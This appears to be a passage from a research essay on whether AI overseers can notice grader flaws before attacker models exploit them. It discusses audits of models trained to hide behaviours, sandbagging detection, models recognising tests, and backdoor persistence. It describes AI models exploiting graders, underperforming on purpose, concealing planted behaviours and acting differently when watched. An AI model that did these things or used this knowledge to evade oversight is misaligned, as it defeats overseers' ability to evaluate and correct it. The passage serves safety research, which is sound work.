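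Scoring is difficult because an agent may exploit a different flaw from the one under study. *AgentXploit* counts an exploit only if it fits an attack path that the same system reported. *ExploitGym* (2026) uses two AI judges to decide whether an attack exploited the flaw under study, and they agreed on 294 of 313 successful attacks.

Without decoys, a useless alarm can look perfect. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) studied whether AI-written programs notice their own failures when their environment changes. In one set of tasks, half of the programs written by Mistral-Medium-3.5 contained a check that raised an alarm every day, whether or not anything had changed. Such a check catches every failure. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers caught between 99% and 100% of planted errors however much they read about how the work was done. But longer accounts made them reject correct work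 more often, by 21 percentage points, which the detection rate alone would never have shown. (The evidence against each planted error was always on the screen, so these were easy errors to catch.)

### An invented example

In a hypothetical test with invented numbers, researchers make 200 copies of an AI grader and plant one flaw in each of 100 of them. Two groups of copies of the same model can submit answers to every grader and see the scores. The noticing group has to say what is wrong with a grader, and may wrongly report flaws in at most five of the 100 sound graders. The exploiting group tries to get full marks. Only the researchers know the right answers, and they count a flaw as exploited when it earns full marks for a wrong answer.

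| Hours per grader | Flaws noticed, out of 100 | Flaws exploited, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 | 50 | 20 |
| 16 | 62 | 48 |
| 64 | 68 | 74 |
| 256 | 70 | 90 |

The noticing group leads at small budgets because suspecting a flaw takes less work than finding an answer that exploits it. By 64 hours, the exploiting group has overtaken it, because that group keeps finding high-scoring answers by trial and error, whether or not it understands why they score well. The noticing group could run the same search, but it can't tell from a high score alone whether the grader is flawed or the answer is right, and it can't guess because its false accusations are limited.

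The totals can't show how safe an overseer would be. At 16 hours, one group notices 62 flaws and the other exploits 48, but the second group may have exploited none or all of the 38 flaws the first group missed. Researchers can find out how many only by comparing the groups' results flaw by flaw. The table also covers unequal budgets. An overseer who spends four hours per grader notices 50 flaws, while an attacker who spends 64 hours exploits 74.

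A hundred flaws are too few to locate the crossing precisely. If the groups' results are independent, the difference between them at 64 hours has a standard error of about six percentage points, as large as the difference. Reducing the standard error to two points would take about 1,000 flaws.

### What would confirm or refute the assumption

Researchers should choose their criteria before they see the results, because noticing will probably lead for some flaws at some budgets whatever the truth is. For each flaw, they can calculate the margin

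m(v) = E(v) / N(v),

where N(v) and E(v) are the smallest budgets at which each group succeeds in, say, nine attempts out of ten. The overseer needs a margin of at least k, where k is again the ratio of the attacker's budget to the overseer's.

The results would confirm the assumption for the systems and flaws in the test if they met these conditions:

- The margin is at least k for every flaw the attacker can exploit within its budget, including the flaws that are hardest to notice.
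- False alarms stay below the chosen limit.
- The margins hold up over several generations of increasingly capable models, including when the overseer is an older model than the attacker.

Either of these results would refute it:

- Attackers reliably exploit some flaw with a budget at which the overseer, with its own share of resources, fails to notice it.
- The margin for the hardest flaws shrinks with each generation of models.

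A shrinking margin counts against the assumption even while the overseer is still ahead. Suppose k is 3 and the margins for the hardest flaws are 16, 8 and 4 in three successive generations. The overseer passes each time, but if the margin halved again, it would be 2 and the overseer would fail.

A single hard flaw that attackers can exploit unnoticed is enough to refute the assumption, provided that other researchers can reproduce the result. Confirming the assumption takes far more evidence. If researchers test 50 randomly chosen hard flaws and find none that attackers can exploit unnoticed, such flaws could still make up almost 6% of the kind they tested, at the usual 95% confidence level.

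### Experiments that already do part of this

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) scored AI agents on both naming a flaw and demonstrating it on the same targets. In 300 runs with access to the source code, the agents named the right class of flaw in 250 and demonstrated it on the running program in 201. In another 300 runs without the source code, they named it in 98 and demonstrated it in all 98. Noticing was therefore more common than exploiting only when the agents could read the code. The gap also depended on the kind of target, since all 49 flaws that the agents named but couldn't demonstrate were in compiled programs rather than websites.

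In the AI Cyber Challenge, each of the seven finalist teams had $85,000 for cloud computing, $50,000 for language models and about six days. They lost points for inaccurate submissions. Besides finding and repairing flaws, their systems had to judge whether 13 reports from automatic code scanners were correct. Five of the reports were false. One team judged ten of the 13 correctly and another judged nine. Teams that accepted a report only when they had an input that triggered the flaw could not show that a report was false.

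Zhang, Park and colleagues write that some flaws were "obvious to identify yet difficult to trigger", which fits the assumption. But the contest gave no points for doing anything with a flaw beyond triggering it. The equal budgets also didn't ensure equal effort, because several systems broke down partway through, one after running out of memory. These systems' scores don't show whether they missed a flaw because it was hard or because they had stopped working.

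Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closer to changing one resource at a time in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting it. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could write up to 25,000 tokens while examining each model, and then made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when its only tool was ordinary conversation. A tool that had another model write varied openings for the examined model to continue raised this to 58.0%. Another tool, which altered the examined model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered it to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they didn't have. Every model had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses weren't penalised, so these figures are little guide to how often the investigator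 would raise false alarms.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers running experiments like these need to know where the flaws are, which is much easier if they plant them. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, tested eight fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of altered inputs to other programs to make them fail. With more than 80 years of processor time, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in 16 programs from a bug-finding contest. Three of these programs also contained 50 known natural bugs between them, and the fuzzers found none of those. The planted bugs were probably easier to find because they were closer to code that ran on ordinary inputs.

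Newer systems do find flaws that nobody planted. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge found 25, but no one knows how many others they missed, so the count doesn't give a detection rate.

How a flaw is planted in a model can matter as much as the flaw itself. Sheshadri and colleagues built an investigator that succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even the harder models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour develops more diffusely during training.

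Planted flaws may also have a recognisable style. *ReplayRCA* (2026) had AI supervisors watch recorded runs of other agents and decide when to intervene. Every failing run came from one of three weaker agents, while 18 of the 25 successful runs came from a stronger one, so a supervisor could have scored well just by distrusting the weaker agents. *ReplayRCA* tested for this by adding more successful runs by the weaker agents. The supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of the weaker agents' successes and 18% of the stronger agent's, so they weren't just distrusting the weaker agents. A matched-budget experiment could include a similar test by having the people who plant the flaws also make harmless changes to the decoys.

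### Underperforming on purpose

The experiment depends on both groups trying their best. If the model doing the exploiting holds back, the assumption may appear true when it is false. In the invented example, if a model could exploit 74 flaws in 64 hours but stopped at 50, noticing would appear to be ahead by 18 flaws. If the model doing the noticing holds back, the assumption appears weaker than it is, which is a safer mistake.

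Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people can detect a model that hides its abilities. Their experiment is one of the closest to the design above, because it had a time limit, investigators who didn't know the answers, and decoys. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers verify the hidden ability. The other three were honest, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

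After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and judged all three honest ones to be underperforming. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. This is still worse than guessing would do on average, though one team and five models are a very small sample.

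Preventing underperformance was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement after training was not a reliable sign that a model had been underperforming. Researchers running a matched-budget experiment don't need to know which models were holding back, so they could train every model on a correct example and then measure its score.

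This remedy is weakest for the flaws that matter most, the ones people don't know how to exploit. Nobody can write correct examples of those exploits to train on, and Taylor and colleagues found that training on other kinds of test questions didn't restore performance. They also caution that a password-locked model may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

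### Recognising the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that the task is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which was which. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model scored highest. The Anthropic models, for example, rose from 0.76 to 0.88 to 0.89.

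These scores measure what models can do when asked, and models may rarely consider unprompted whether they are being tested. The scores also depend on honest answers, since a model could pretend not to recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one group of researchers found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. Another group found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But the paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

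The main problem for the matched-budget experiment is the rise in test recognition from one model generation to the next. If newer models recognise tests more often and hold back on exploitation when they do, E(v) will appear to rise and the margin will appear to persist or even grow. A model might instead attack more freely in a test because it expects no real consequences. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognisable a test is alongside its results. Researchers could then check whether the margin differs between tasks that models easily recognise as tests and tasks they usually mistake for real work.

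### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Even honest results from today's models may not hold for their successors. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, studies how the effort needed to keep a model safe grows with its size, using the formula

B(N) = aN<sup>α</sup>.

Here B is the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target, and N is the size of the model, not the N(v) above. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. If α is above 1, it grows faster and eventually exceeds any budget proportional to the model's size. Canale published his criteria before analysing the results, and researchers running a matched-budget experiment should do the same.

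In tests on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, he estimated α at −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes. Both estimates for the whole range are well below 1, but the growth rate rose towards 1 among the larger models. The result for a planted backdoor was inconclusive. At most a few hundred training examples removed the backdoor when the trainer knew its trigger, but it survived training at four of the five model sizes when the trainer did not.

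Canale also proves that small models can give a misleadingly low estimate of α when the total effort combines several kinds of problem. For example, suppose that

B(N) = 100N<sup>0.5</sup> + 0.01N<sup>1.5</sup>.

The first term could represent common problems, and the second a rare kind whose contribution grows quickly. For sizes from 1 to 100, the second term contributes at most 1% of the total, and a curve fitted to this range gives an α of about 0.5. At a size of one million, the second term contributes 99%, and the effort grows with an exponent of about 1.5.

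The effort needed to notice flaws could grow in the same way. The average margin across all flaws might stay steady for years while the margin for one rare kind collapsed, so researchers should fit a separate trend for each kind. They could also predict the next generation's margins before measuring them. If the measured margins are repeatedly lower than predicted, the overseer's lead is shrinking faster than researchers had estimated.
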